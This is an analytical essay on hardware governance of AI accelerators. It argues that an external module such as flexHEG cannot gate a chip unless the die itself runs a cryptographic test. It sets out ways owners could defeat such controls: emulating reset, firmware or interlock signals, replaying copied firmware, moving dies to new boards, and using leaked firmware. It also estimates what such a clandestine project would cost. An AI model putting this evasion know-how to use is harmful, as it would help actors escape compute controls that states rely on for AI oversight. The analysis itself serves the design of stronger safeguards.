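# Why an external module alone cannot gate an unmodified AI accelerator, and what the chip itself must check

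## The chip, the module and what gating means

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. The graphics processors (GPUs) that Nvidia sells to data centres are the best-known kind. Developers of large models need thousands of accelerators, and only a few companies can make them. Several proposals for international agreements on AI therefore look for ways states could limit, or at least check, what their rivals do with these chips.

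One tool in such proposals is an external module, a device separate from the chip's silicon, designed to let the accelerator run only while its owner follows agreed rules. But the owner has the hardware and can remove the module. Whether the accelerator still works without it depends on what the chip itself checks and which signals it needs from outside.

### From the die to the server

The innermost layer is the die, the single piece of silicon that holds the accelerator's circuits. The die of Nvidia's H100 accelerator has 80 billion transistors (Ansari 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). Most of them do arithmetic, but some form small general-purpose processors that manage the chip. Nvidia reportedly puts 10 to 40 of these processors on each GPU, and some of them have access to everything in the GPU, including the memory controllers (Petrie and Aarne 2025, *Technical Options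 for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*). Signals that stay on the die are much harder for an outsider to read or change than signals that leave it.

The package connects the die to the contacts underneath and to several stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which hold the model's weights and working data. An H100 moves about 3 terabytes per second between die and memory, all within the package. The package sits on the board, a printed circuit that also carries the power supply and connectors. Boards go into servers, where a conventional processor (the host) assigns work, network cards connect to other servers, and a small management controller monitors the machine. In Nvidia's NVL72 rack, each compute tray holds four accelerators, two host processors and four network cards, and separate switches link all 72 accelerators in the rack.

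Apart from the memory traffic, everything the die needs has to come in through the package's contacts:

| Signal | Where it comes from | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Regulators on the board, fed by the server | Runs every circuit; Nvidia's B200 turns up to 1,200 watts into heat |
| Clock | An oscillator on the board or in the server | Sets the timing, which circuits on the die multiply up to working speed |
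| Reset | Control logic on the board or in the server | Returns the die to a known state and starts it up |
| Firmware | A memory chip on the board, or the host | Supplies the low-level code that sets up and manages the chip |
| Host data | The host processor, at up to 128 gigabytes per second on an H100 | Brings in programs and inputs, carries out results |
| Links to other accelerators | Neighbouring chips and switches, at 900 gigabytes per second on an H100 | Lets many chips share one job |

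A module could sit across any of these lines. Closer to the die, it can observe more but has to keep up with far more data. Petrie and Aarne consider the network card a promising place because operators can already swap it for another manufacturer's and traffic to the wider network has to pass through it. Traffic between accelerators in the same rack bypasses the card, though the card can also read an accelerator's memory directly. The server's management module is even easier to replace, but it is off the main data path, and an attacker could more easily feed it false readings.

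### Why put the control outside the chip

The die is the obvious place for a control because tampering is hardest there. Treaty proposals still include external modules for reasons of trust and time.

The trust problem has already come up in practice. CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips* reports that the Cyberspace Administration of China demanded documentation of an alleged backdoor in the H20, a chip that Nvidia makes for Chinese data centres within the limits of US export controls. Nvidia replied in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that its GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". An outside party cannot easily settle such a dispute by examining the chip. A survey by Ilhan and colleagues, cited by Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*,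 found that no single technique for verifying a chip's design and manufacture gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. Malicious circuitry can enter through a design block bought from a third party, tiny changes to the silicon's chemistry, or a swap of dies at packaging, and no later patch can remove it.

Checks run by the manufacturer do not help here. *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Nvidia now requires cloud operators outside the United States to run its Fleet Intelligence verification. That may be enough for American export policy, but a rival state would have to take Nvidia's word for the result.

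A module gives states less to agree on than a whole chip does. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) criticize existing commercial security modules because they are often tied to the manufacturer's proprietary systems and were designed to a deadline, with lesser threats in mind. States could instead start from open-source designs, or design a new module together and justify each choice to one another. Failing that, each of two rival blocs could supply its own processor built to the same specification, and the device would lock whenever the outputs disagreed. Both blocs would still have to trust the enclosure around the part that compares the outputs, so Aarne and Petrie suggest nesting one bloc's enclosure inside the other's.

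The other reason is the time it would take to replace existing chips. Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to build new security hardware into all the leading accelerator designs, and that older chips would stay useful for frontier work for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. Together that is roughly four to eight years from the day manufacturers start, or longer if the stock of chips grows more slowly than it has. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, cite a count by the research group Epoch AI of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. They think devices outside the chip might cover accelerators with no built-in security, but leave open whether this would work in every case.

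Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) reach a similar view in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. Features on the chip could give the clearest picture of how it is used, but they depend on suppliers the other side does not trust. States could jointly vet external devices and fit them to chips already in service, although the strongest versions would need redesigned hardware next to the chip. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get round both on-chip features and external devices until much more research is done.

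The main published design for an external module is flexHEG, short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. It is based on a concept by David Dalrymple, and the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency commissioned the reports describing it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes two parts. A guarantee processor, ideally open source, sits between the accelerator and the outside world, reads the data going in and out, and encrypts and signs it. A secure enclosure surrounds the accelerator, its memory and the guarantee processor, and wipes their secret keys if it detects a break-in. An owner could use flexHEG to prove, for example, that a model took less than some amount of computation to train, without revealing how it was trained. The guarantee processor could also enforce rules, for instance by blocking the accelerator unless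 the owner installs an approved update every three months. An earlier report, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024), proposed that the enclosure respond to tampering by permanently disabling the accelerator, for example by blowing many microscopic fuses on it. Those fuses are on the accelerator's own chip, so a design that uses them is not wholly external. The 2025 version made disabling the accelerator optional.

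### Gate, binding, unmodified

Gating an accelerator means making useful computation impossible without permission from someone with the authority to give it. A switch on the power line that lets power through only after receiving a valid permission gates the accelerator for as long as the switch stays in place. Slowing an accelerator to a hundredth of its speed until permission is given can also count as gating, because the accelerator still computes but is too slow to be practical for training a large model.

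A module is binding if the chip cannot do useful work without it. The power switch fails this test if the owner can bypass it with a piece of wire. The replacement argument extends this concern to every other signal a module might control. On-die cooperation could make a module binding. This term covers any circuit, fuse or fixed code on the die that makes the chip depend on the module, such as a circuit that keeps the arithmetic units idle until a fresh permission arrives.

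"Unmodified" can mean that the silicon is unchanged, or that both the silicon and the firmware are. Petrie and Aarne think it may be possible to write new firmware for existing accelerators that requires occasional authorisation from the manufacturer or a regulator. A chip running such firmware would have the same silicon as before but would need something from outside in order to work. If the chip has secure boot, fixed on-die code checks that firmware carries the manufacturer's signature before it runs, so only the manufacturer could make this change. The same check would stop the owner from restoring the old firmware, provided the chip also rejects out-of-date versions. The new requirement would therefore depend on a check already built into the silicon. On an accelerator without secure boot, the owner could remove the new firmware about as easily as an external module.

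### Showing and stopping

Verification shows what a chip did, while enforcement stops it from doing something. Many devices can verify but not enforce. Of the eight treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, four include verification by devices outside the chip and four include kill switches, and the two groups overlap only partly.

Some recent work on external devices aims only at verification. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses external sensors on the supply current of an Nvidia H200 to check whether the chip is doing the work its operator declared. Cankaya and colleagues propose a device for a whole data centre, which taps the lines to the outside world and records a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of everything that passes. An auditor can later pick hashes at random and demand the original data, which is checked in a separate facility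 that keeps it confidential. If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 random checks have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false record. Optical splitters let each side watch what the other side's equipment receives, so neither has to trust a processor that the other supplied.

Neither device can stop a chip, and neither needs to. If the owner disconnects one, its record breaks off, and that break is evidence as long as someone is in a position to notice it. Cankaya and colleagues therefore assume that the data centre is physically monitored, so that no traffic can bypass the device.

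Enforcement needs stronger physical protection than verification. For verification, Petrie and Aarne ask only for a tamper-evident enclosure, which shows afterwards that someone opened it. For promises about future use, they want a tamper-responsive enclosure, which permanently disables the accelerator before an attacker can reach the control logic or the keys. Enforcement also carries a political risk, because a mechanism that can stop a rival's chips is a possible weapon. Baker and colleagues advise caution with verification tools that can also be used for enforcement, for example by requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

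How strong the security must be depends on who is trying to cheat. Petrie and Aarne class both companies under domestic regulation and states under a verification treaty as covert cheaters, who must avoid being caught, since a state willing to cheat openly would have no need to fool the verifiers. A company can involve only a few trusted people before the risk of a whistleblower becomes serious, although dozens of employees took part in the Volkswagen emissions scandal. A state might be able to involve hundreds of specialists, and might have helped design the module it wants to defeat.

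A state that has decided to break its commitments openly does not care about being caught. According to Petrie and Aarne, it could put thousands of experts to work on the hardware. But to escape a licensing scheme it may have to modify thousands or millions of accelerators, whereas an attacker stealing a model's weights may need to compromise only one device. Each modification takes time and equipment, and the work ruins some chips.

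Ansari argues that governance hardware should aim for the kind of tamper-evident assurance that the International Atomic Energy Agency relies on, rather than absolute tamper-proofing. This seems right for a state that cheats covertly, because it fears leaving evidence. Tamper evidence does little against a state that cheats openly, since other states already know about the violation. The main concern then is whether the chips keep running, so a binding module matters most in this case. Even then, the module need not be perfect. Petrie and Aarne's test is whether circumvention costs more than it is worth to most actors in most circumstances.

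### Keys, signatures, nonces and fuses

A chip that checks for a module or a permission must be able to distinguish a genuine message from a fake, and most designs do this with a few standard tools.

A key pair is two mathematically linked numbers. The holder keeps the private key secret and can hand the public key to anyone, because nobody can feasibly work out the private key from the public one.

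A signature is a short string that the holder of a private key computes from that key and a message. Anyone with the public key can check it, and changing one character of the message makes the check fail. For accelerators, a licence is a signed message that permits a stated amount of further use.

A shared-key authentication code does a similar job to a signature, using one secret key that both sides hold. It needs simpler circuitry, but anyone who extracts the key from a device can forge messages to every device that holds the same key. A chip that checks signatures stores only a public key, which can't be used to forge messages, so an attacker has to replace the key or skip the check.

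A nonce is a number used once. If the chip generates a random nonce and accepts only a licence that contains it, a copy of last month's licence won't work. Encryption also uses nonces, and Petrie and Aarne warn that under AES-GCM, a widely used scheme, reusing one even once could let an attacker infer the secret key.

A fuse on a chip is a tiny element that circuitry can set once and cannot reset. Setting an ordinary fuse breaks a connection, while setting an antifuse uses a high voltage to make a permanent one. Manufacturers use both types to store small amounts of permanent data, such as a device's key or the oldest firmware version it will accept. A chip designed to require a particular pattern of fuses would stop working permanently if that pattern changed.

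## The replacement argument, step by step

An owner can escape an external module by replacing it with another device, without breaking into it or working out how it makes its decisions. An accelerator receives only signals, so any device that sends suitable ones will keep it running. Engineers call such a substitute an emulator. According to the replacement argument, the owner can build one for any module that the chip does not check for.

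The main parts of this argument have already been published. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to stating it, noting that an attacker who never breaches the chip "may find weaknesses at its interfaces allowing disassembly and reassembly". The formal version of the argument, its four premises and its application to particular designs are reconstructed from such remarks.

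### The chip as a state machine

Engineers often describe a digital circuit as a state machine. At each tick of the clock, what the circuit has stored and what it receives together determine what it stores next and what it sends out. For an accelerator with an external module, the rule is

(s′, y) = F(s, x, m)

Here s is everything the chip currently stores, x is what the host sends, m is what the module sends, y is the chip's output and s′ is what the chip stores at the next tick. F is the rule. The layout of the silicon and any code the manufacturer built permanently into the die determine F.

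F takes m as an input, but not the source of m. Suppose a chip runs once with the genuine module and once with an emulator, from the same starting state and with the same host inputs. If the emulator's first signal matches the module's, the chip's next state and output match too. By the same reasoning, they match at every later tick for as long as the signals agree, so the chip does the same work in both runs.

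An emulator only has to send signals that let the chip keep doing useful work, even if they differ from the module's. For each state s, let A(s) be the set of those signals. A module might run thousands of lines of code to decide whether a training run complies with a treaty, but if the decision reaches the chip as a single "go" signal, then A(s) contains that signal and the emulator only has to send it. So a module is not binding if an attacker can always produce some member of A(s) without the module.

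A random-number generator complicates this slightly because it can make a chip behave differently in two runs with the same inputs. An attacker's recording of the module's past signals still works unless the random number affects which signals the chip accepts. In that case, the recording soon stops working and the attacker has to compute new answers.

### Four premises

This shows that a chip cannot distinguish a good emulator from a module. To conclude that an owner could and would build one, the argument needs four premises:

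- The attacker can learn the interface, meaning which signals the chip expects and when.
- The attacker can reproduce those signals, at the speed the chip needs, without the module.
- The die can come away from the module undamaged.
- The work costs less than the freed chips are worth.

Learning the interface is usually the easiest part, because several companies build boards and servers around the same chip and need to know how to connect it. Keeping the interface secret would also be awkward under a treaty in which states design the module together.

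An attacker who gets the chips before anyone fits the module may not need to separate the two. Petrie and Aarne warn that a retrofitted module therefore needs extra supply-chain security, and that it may be easier to decouple than integrated hardware. If the guarantee processor is on the main die, the same manufacturing mask prints it and the rest of the chip, so nobody can divert a batch of chips that lack it.

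The cost premise comes down to simple arithmetic. Let C be the one-off cost of developing the method, c the cost of converting one chip, n the number of chips, q the fraction that survive and v the value of a working chip. The attacker gains if

q × n × v > C + n × c

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) treats a well-funded clandestine project, for example one with a billion dollars, as the main adversary. Suppose the project spends the whole billion on development. Suppose also, purely for illustration, that converting each chip costs a further $2,000, nine in ten chips survive, and a working chip is worth $30,000. The project then breaks even if it converts 40,000 chips. It loses about $750 million if it converts 10,000 and gains about $24 billion if it converts a million.

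The formula assumes that a locked chip is worth nothing to its owner. This is roughly true once a state has broken a treaty and stopped receiving permissions, so it loses little if a conversion attempt ruins its chips. An owner whose chips still run with permission has more to lose from a failed conversion.

### A module on the reset line

In the simplest design, the module controls the chip's reset line. The chip stays in its starting state while the reset signal is on, and the module turns the signal off only when it has a valid permission. The chip receives only one bit from the module, even if the module has strong cryptography and well-protected keys. A(s) contains a single value, "released", which is the same for every chip of that type and never changes.

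Like any ordinary board, the emulator has to hold the chip in reset until power and clock are stable, then release it. The die can stay in its package and the package on its board. A module that switches the power or the clock is just as easy to replace. Petrie and colleagues, in their 2024 interim report, mention throttling power as one way for a secure processor to enforce rules. Without the enclosure in their design, an ordinary power regulator would do the emulator's job.

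Designers could add a dead-man's switch to the die, a circuit that stops the chip unless a pulse arrives from the module every minute. But if the pulse is always the same, a timer can produce it and replace the module. An on-die circuit that responds to the module is therefore not enough to make the module binding.

The same problem arises with the trusted platform module (TPM), which is often a separate chip. A TPM records which software a computer has started and releases secrets only if the record matches what is expected. In *Documenting the proposal for TPM 2.0 security*, an exchange on the Linux kernel mailing list, one developer notes that this protection had always depended on a secure link between the TPM and the processor, including control over reset. Someone who can reset the TPM without resetting the computer can start its record over.

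### A module that delivers the start-up firmware

The chip needs firmware to start, and that firmware comes from outside the die, so a module could instead store it and deliver it only with permission. A wire or a timer could no longer replace the module, because m is now a whole file and the chip will not work properly without it.

However, the file is the same at every start. An attacker who has had permission once can copy it as it travels to the chip and deliver the copy from an ordinary memory chip, so the emulator only has to be a storage device. Nearly all the cost is in getting the first copy, because each further accelerator needs little more than a memory chip and the work of fitting it.

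Secure boot does not prevent this, because the copied file also carries the manufacturer's signature. Rejecting out-of-date versions does not help either, because the owner can keep using the current version indefinitely. Secure boot does run on the die, but it checks who approved the firmware, and a binding module would need the die to check whether the module is still present.

Petrie and Aarne discuss a more demanding version in which the enclosure takes the module's role. It relies on a physically unclonable function, or PUF, which derives a secret key from small manufacturing differences in a physical object. The object could be a conductive mesh in the enclosure's wall. The firmware is stored encrypted, and the key exists only while the mesh is intact, so cutting into the enclosure leaves the chip without usable firmware.

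Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that a sophisticated attacker needs to obtain the firmware only once to unlock every device. A rogue employee of the manufacturer could leak it. They also consider encrypting the tuned coefficients that an accelerator needs in order to run. Coefficients that differ from chip to chip would be harder to reuse, but an attacker who learned the tuning procedure could produce them for each chip, and someone could leak that procedure too.

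The same weakness affects other ways of disabling a chip by deletion. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that an enclosure could respond to tampering by deleting the key a GPU needs to boot, as some commercial security modules already do, or the calibration constants for its input and output circuits. Petrie and colleagues, in their 2025 report, mention wiping the boot ROM, the memory that holds the chip's start-up code, as a makeshift measure for early systems. Deletion works well for protecting model weights or a private key if the device holds the only copy, but poorly for disabling hardware if other copies exist and the attacker can write one back.

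### flexHEG's interlock

The strongest external design so far is the interlock that Petrie and Aarne propose for flexHEG. An interlock sits on the accelerator's main data path, which is ideally the only way for data and instructions to reach the chip, so it can block traffic as well as read it.

Petrie and Aarne see it as an advantage that an interlock can treat the accelerator as a black box. The interlock's designers do not have to understand or trust the chip's internal workings, and they need less information from the manufacturer, so they could adapt the interlock to new accelerators quickly.

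An emulator for an interlock has to carry real traffic. On an H100, it must use the correct protocol at every port and, if the interlock covers the links to other accelerators, carry hundreds of gigabytes per second. This takes serious engineering, and no timer or memory chip can do it. But the emulator does not have to count operations, check rules or keep logs, because the interlock does those things for the other parties to the agreement. The accelerator needs only the data and the instructions, which the emulator can pass on without inspecting them.

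The emulator can even be simpler than the genuine device. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all of an H100's traffic with other accelerators would take computing power equal to about 3 per cent of the chip's own, and encrypting its memory traffic about 11 per cent. Ansari adds that published work has not yet addressed how much performance a chip would lose if a separate processor handled all its input and output. An emulator doesn't need encryption or rule-checking, so it avoids most of this overhead.

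Often the attacker would not have to design an emulator. If an accelerator was on sale before the interlock existed, its standard board, network card and switches already carry the same traffic, so the original server can serve as the emulator for a retrofitted interlock. A black-box design makes this almost unavoidable, because an accelerator that works with the interlock unmodified also works without it.

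Interlocks encrypt their traffic with keys they exchange with one another, so an accelerator without an interlock cannot read it. This would keep stripped chips out of a cluster of compliant ones and stop them from using models that leave such a cluster in encrypted form. It would not stop an owner who has stripped 10,000 accelerators from connecting them to each other and training a new model without any compliant chips.

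How far the argument applies depends on where the interlock is. Petrie and Aarne list four options: a block on the accelerator die, a small separate die beside it, a part of the high-bandwidth memory, or a separate relay or switch. A relay or switch is the easiest to replace. Replacing a neighbouring die or a memory stack is much harder because it means rebuilding the package. If the interlock is on the accelerator die, it is part of F, and the attacker cannot remove it without altering the silicon.

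The 2024 interim report by Petrie and colleagues describes an interlock that prevents the accelerator from executing instructions unless the secure processor has marked them as permitted. This could describe two different designs. In one, the interlock discards unmarked instructions before they reach the chip, so an emulator can let everything through. The other already relies on the chip's cooperation, because circuits on the accelerator check for the mark and an emulator would have to forge it.

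### If the module supplies a secret

An attacker can obtain or produce the reset signal, the firmware and the traffic without the module. The best reply is to make the module supply a secret that the chip needs.

A circuit on the die could start the arithmetic units only after the module sends a particular 256-bit number. An attacker could not feasibly guess the number, but could record it when the module sends it and build an emulator that sends it again. If all chips use the same number, one recording unlocks them all, as with the firmware.

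Giving each chip its own number is better, because the attacker has to make a separate recording for every chip while that chip's module still works. This adds work to each conversion, but it does not stop a state that plans to leave a treaty, which may have years of legitimate operation to make the recordings. Encrypting the number on its way to the chip does not help if the encrypted message is the same each time, because the attacker can replay it without decrypting it.

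So the chip has to require something new each time that nobody could have recorded earlier. Petrie proposes blocks on the die that generate a random nonce, send it out and keep working only if a signed licence for that nonce comes back. The nonce is part of s, so A(s) changes with every request, and only the holder of the private key can find a member of A(s). Each block has the matching public key wired into its circuits. Petrie treats everything outside the block as untrusted, including the on-chip logic that carries the messages. An emulator that had recorded every nonce and licence ever issued still could not answer the next request.

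A fixed secret can also last longer if the chip uses it up a little at a time. Petrie describes a backup block without cryptography, in case someone finds a flaw in the cryptographic algorithms. The block and the authorising body share 10,000 secret bits. For each licence, the block picks 50 positions at random, and the licence must contain the bits at those positions. After 100 monthly licences, an eavesdropper has seen at most 5,000 bits. A new request will then typically include about 25 bits that the eavesdropper does not know, which leaves 2²⁵ (roughly 34 million) possibilities. If the block takes a second to check each attempt, trying them all takes about a year. The protection weakens with every licence, so the scheme suits a chip with a limited working life. It also needs a random-number generator and a comparison circuit on the die.

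### Why binding needs a test on the die

Suppose a module is binding even though the attacker knows the interface, can separate the die intact and has the resources to do the work. Then the attacker cannot build an emulator that always sends a member of A(s). The chip must therefore respond differently to the module's signals than to the attacker's best imitation of them, and the difference must depend on something the attacker cannot compute or copy. F alone determines how the chip responds, and F is in the silicon. Under these premises, a module can be binding only if the die tests for something the attacker cannot compute or copy.

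No published source derives this result in these terms, but it follows directly from the state-machine description. The chip can test the module without a circuit that compares two numbers and outputs yes or no. For example, an accelerator could agree a new encryption key with its module at every start and decrypt all its instructions with that key. Only the genuine module could agree the right key, so with a false module the instructions would come out as gibberish and the chip could do no useful work, even though no part of it rejected the module.

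The test ties the chip to a key, and only indirectly to a particular device. If every module holds the same private key, an attacker who extracts it from one can build emulators for all of them. Pairing, in which each chip accepts only its own module's key, forces the attacker to extract the keys one by one.

The 2024 flexHEG interim report by Petrie and colleagues prefers a separate secure processor because outsiders could audit it more easily than a block inside a closed-source chip. It identifies a major potential downside, which is that someone could intercept or tamper with the supply chain to get "unrestricted accelerator chips". A footnote makes an exception for an accelerator that is cryptographically paired so that it cannot operate without a particular secure processor. This exception amounts to the on-die test, since an accelerator can depend on one particular processor only if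 something on the accelerator can recognise it. The report does not explain how to do this, and lists how to pair separate components securely as a question for future work.

O'Gara and colleagues also recommend pairing, in which, as they describe it, components compare identifiers and stop working in unfamiliar combinations. If an identifier is only a serial number, an emulator can report the right one. To count as a test in the sense needed here, pairing has to make each component prove that it holds a secret key, with a new challenge each time.

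TPM protection has developed in a similar way and also relies on something kept on the processor's side. *CPU to TPM Bus Protection Guidance* (2023), from the Trusted Computing Group, which writes the TPM standard, deals with an attacker who moves a TPM to another computer and repeats the messages that would normally make it release its secrets. The solution is a secret held on the original computer, for example in the processor, without which the TPM releases nothing. This makes the TPM useless without its computer, but the computer can still run without the TPM, so a treaty needs protection in the opposite direction.

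A later draft, the Trusted Computing Group's *TPM Active Interposer Mitigation Guidance for Data Centers* (2026), considers a stronger attacker who controls the connection between the processor and the TPM. This attacker sends the true record of which software has started to a second TPM, possibly emulated, and a false record to the genuine TPM. The draft rejects a fixed secret as a defense here, because an attacker who controls the start-up code can misuse any secret the code can read. Its preferred solution is a root of trust, a small trusted security component, inside the processor's package. This component records which firmware ran and which TPM the processor was talking to, so a remote verifier can detect the switch. The draft excludes attacks that open the package.

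A chip could issue fresh challenges and get correct answers from its genuine interlock while its data travels by another route. The attacker would need to emulate only the data path and could leave the interlock connected to answer the challenges. To prevent this, the accelerator would have to accept data and instructions only over a link protected by a key that it shares with the interlock. A module that only passes on time-limited permissions does not have this problem, because it still controls whether the chip gets permission, however the data travels.

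In *Documenting the proposal for TPM 2.0 security*, a developer argues that securing a separate TPM against hardware tampering would require new technology in the processor, and that the whole TPM might as well be built into the processor at that point. The conclusion is less clear for a treaty, because states that distrust the accelerator's maker could inspect a small key check on the die more easily than a complete governance processor.

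### Three ways out

If one of the premises is false, an external module could gate the accelerator without a test on the die.

An enclosure that destroys the accelerator when someone opens it would prevent an attacker from separating an intact die from the module. Petrie and Aarne describe one method, a high-voltage discharge from capacitors, that requires no change to the main die. The chip would then not need to recognise the module. This works only for chips that are already inside their enclosures when the owner receives them, so diverted chips remain a concern. Security then depends entirely on whether the enclosure can destroy the chip before an attacker disables the mechanism.

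The attacker cannot reproduce what the module contributes if the module includes a part that nobody else can supply. High-bandwidth memory is the most likely candidate. Petrie and Aarne consider it a promising place for flexHEG logic if future memory stacks include processors, partly because all leading accelerators need it and it is difficult to make. Removing the module would then also remove the accelerator's memory. This protection would last only while the attacker could not get compatible memory without the extra logic, so older stock and new suppliers would gradually weaken it.

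Finally, the chip may already contain a suitable test. Petrie's *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024) proposes a licence check in the accelerator's firmware. Each licence specifies the number of clock cycles allowed, the chip it is for and a licence number. When the chip starts or uses up its allowance, it looks for a valid licence with a higher number than any it has used. It records the new number and adds the licensed cycles to its allowance. The chip halts when the allowance runs out. The stored number prevents the owner from reusing a licence, as a nonce does in the on-die blocks.

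This design is consistent with the argument, because the test still runs on the die, even though the manufacturer added it after the silicon was made. An external module could deliver the licences, but so could any other channel, and removing the module would not unlock the chip. The weak points are the protections that the firmware relies on. O'Gara and colleagues call secure non-volatile memory essential to the scheme, and they warn that existing security components were not designed to resist an owner who has physical access and is trying to unlock the chip.

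## Rebuilding the board or the package

The replacement argument works only if the owner can separate the die from the module in working order, and if doing so costs less than the freed chip is worth. The difficulty depends mostly on where the module is. If it is on the board, workshops in China already do very similar work commercially. If it is inside the package, the joints are much smaller and surrounded by hard resin, and there is little public evidence that anyone can undo them without ruining the chip.

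If a module plugs into a slot or switches the reset line, the owner can bypass it without rebuilding the board. Rebuilding becomes necessary when the board is part of the protection, for example because the module and the lines it controls lie between the board's inner layers. The owner can then move the chip to a board without a module.

### Chips on new boards

On a gaming graphics card, the graphics chip and its memory chips sit next to each other on the board. The graphics chip comes in a small package, with the die mounted on a base that has solder balls underneath. Technicians can melt the solder and move the whole package to another board, with the die still inside.

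Chinese factories were rebuilding graphics cards by late 2023, around the time the United States stopped exports of Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card to China. Tom's Hardware's *Sidestepping GPU ban, Chinese factories dismantle and transform Nvidia RTX 4090* describes workers moving the graphics chip and memory from the cards to a different board with a slimmer cooler. The rebuilt cards took up two slots in a computer, where some of the originals took up four, so a server could hold four or more of them. The factories sold the old boards and coolers, sometimes for less than $50.

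Workshops then began adding memory. A kit that sells in China for about $142 contains a cooler and a custom board with room for memory chips on both sides and most of the small components already in place. A later Tom's Hardware article describes how a Russian technician known as VIK-on used such a board to double an RTX 4090's memory to 48 gigabytes. Twelve extra memory chips at $24 each bring the cost to $430, although VIK-on had spares from broken cards. Harper, in *Wild GeForce RTX 4090 Mod Upgrades VRAM To 48GB*, calls the job high-risk and credits its success to VIK-on's experience.

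Prices suggest how often a commercial workshop can afford to ruin a chip. The finished 48-gigabyte cards sold for about $3,320 in China. A workshop that paid the original card's list price of $1,599, plus $430 for the upgrade, had about $1,290 left for labour, failures and profit. A workshop that paid the card's late-2023 price in China, $2,700, had less than $200 left and would have lost money if it ruined more than about one chip in fourteen. These prices come from different years, so the estimate is rough. Still, workshops with margins like these cannot be destroying a large share of their chips.

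The work has since moved on to the RTX 5090, which the United States also does not allow Nvidia to sell in China. TechRadar's *Watch how Chinese are converting thousands of Geforce RTX 5090 cards* describes a video of a factory where robotic arms remove the chips, machines place and solder them onto new boards, and a camera system inspects the result. Schräer's *China: Aus GeForce RTX 5090 Gaming-Grafikkarten werden KI-Beschleuniger* (2026) describes footage published in October of a professionally organised workshop doing the same with cards from several brands. Schräer notes that the footage does not show how many cards the workshop converts, where they came from or who buys them. In September, a Shenzhen company was offering an RTX 5090 with 96 gigabytes of memory, three times the normal amount, for $3,888, according to Tom's Hardware's *China-modified Nvidia RTX 5090 with massive 96GB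 of memory appears on Alibaba*. The listing doesn't prove that the card works as described.

The 48-gigabyte cards also needed different firmware. At start-up, the firmware checks that the device ID it expects matches the one in the chip, and VIK-on's card ran on a leaked, modified version. Harper reports that leaked files also made the custom boards possible, and that VIK-on suspects the files came from Nvidia. Repair technicians had already used altered firmware to switch off faulty memory channels and save cards that would otherwise have been scrapped.

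A check of this kind matches firmware to a chip, so it would not reveal that a governance module was missing from the board. If the chip accepts only signed firmware, as the H100 does according to the product brief quoted in Petrie's *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, the workshop needs a signed file that suits the new board. One leaked file could serve every card. An owner who copies the original board and leaves out only the module may not need new firmware.

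### Repairing data-centre accelerators

Gaming cards are cheap enough to practise on, but the best public evidence about more expensive chips comes from repair shops. *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms*, a July 2025 Reuters story carried by BNN Bloomberg, reports that about a dozen small companies in China were repairing Nvidia's data-centre accelerators, mostly H100s and A100s. One Shenzhen firm repaired up to 500 a month, charged 10,000 to 20,000 yuan ($1,400 to $2,800) each, and had a room for 256 servers where it tested repaired chips under realistic conditions. Another Shenzhen firm could repair up to 200 a month and charged about 10 per cent of the chip's original price.

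Thubron reports in *China sees surge in Nvidia AI chip repair businesses despite export bans* that an H100 cost $45,000 to $53,000 on the Chinese black market at the time, so the larger firm's fee was about 3 to 6 per cent of the price of a replacement. Judging by the number of paying customers, using restricted products without Nvidia's approved support appears to be workable, although Nvidia told Reuters that it was "a nonstarter, both technically and economically".

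But an accelerator can be repaired without moving it to a new board. Reuters lists software testing, fan repair, finding and fixing board and memory faults, and replacing broken parts, none of which necessarily involves taking the main package off its board. Memory repair is ambiguous because an H100's memory is inside the package. The chip can be set to avoid faulty rows, so a shop could fix some memory faults without opening the package.

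GamersNexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025), an on-site investigation by a hardware review outlet, comes closer. Its reporters found independent shops that salvage chips from the dead boards of banned GPUs and rebuild them with more memory than Nvidia's own versions. One person they met in mainland China did not consider it difficult to remove a GPU from its board and replace its solder balls. However, the ban covers gaming cards such as the RTX 4090 as well as data-centre chips, and workshops add memory to the gaming cards. The investigation therefore does not establish that anyone routinely moves H100s between boards.

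An H100 should in one way be easier to move to a new board than an RTX 4090. Its memory is inside the package, so the workshop transfers one large part instead of a graphics chip and a dozen memory chips. But a larger package bends more as it heats and cools, and one poor joint under it can disable a high-speed link. The new board also has to deliver up to 700 watts and carry hundreds of gigabytes per second to neighbouring accelerators. The newest racks add liquid cooling and shared trays, so a workshop would have to reproduce a larger assembly.

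These difficulties seem unlikely to stop a state for long. Server makers already produce suitable boards, dead accelerators are another source, and ordinary electronics factories have machines for removing and soldering large packages. Experience in the gaming-card trade suggests that a workshop can lower its failure rate with practice. It is therefore reasonable to assume that an owner can separate the chip intact from a module on the board, though nobody has published a failure rate for data-centre accelerators.

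### Inside the package

Moving the module into the package makes it harder to bypass, because the owner then has to take the package apart. When the module is on the board, the workshops can leave the die on its substrate and change only the board.

In an H100, the die and its memory stacks sit next to each other on an interposer, a thin slab of silicon with very fine wiring. The interposer carries and connects them, as a board does for ordinary chips. Tiny solder joints called microbumps connect the die and each memory stack to the interposer, and larger bumps connect the interposer to the package's base.

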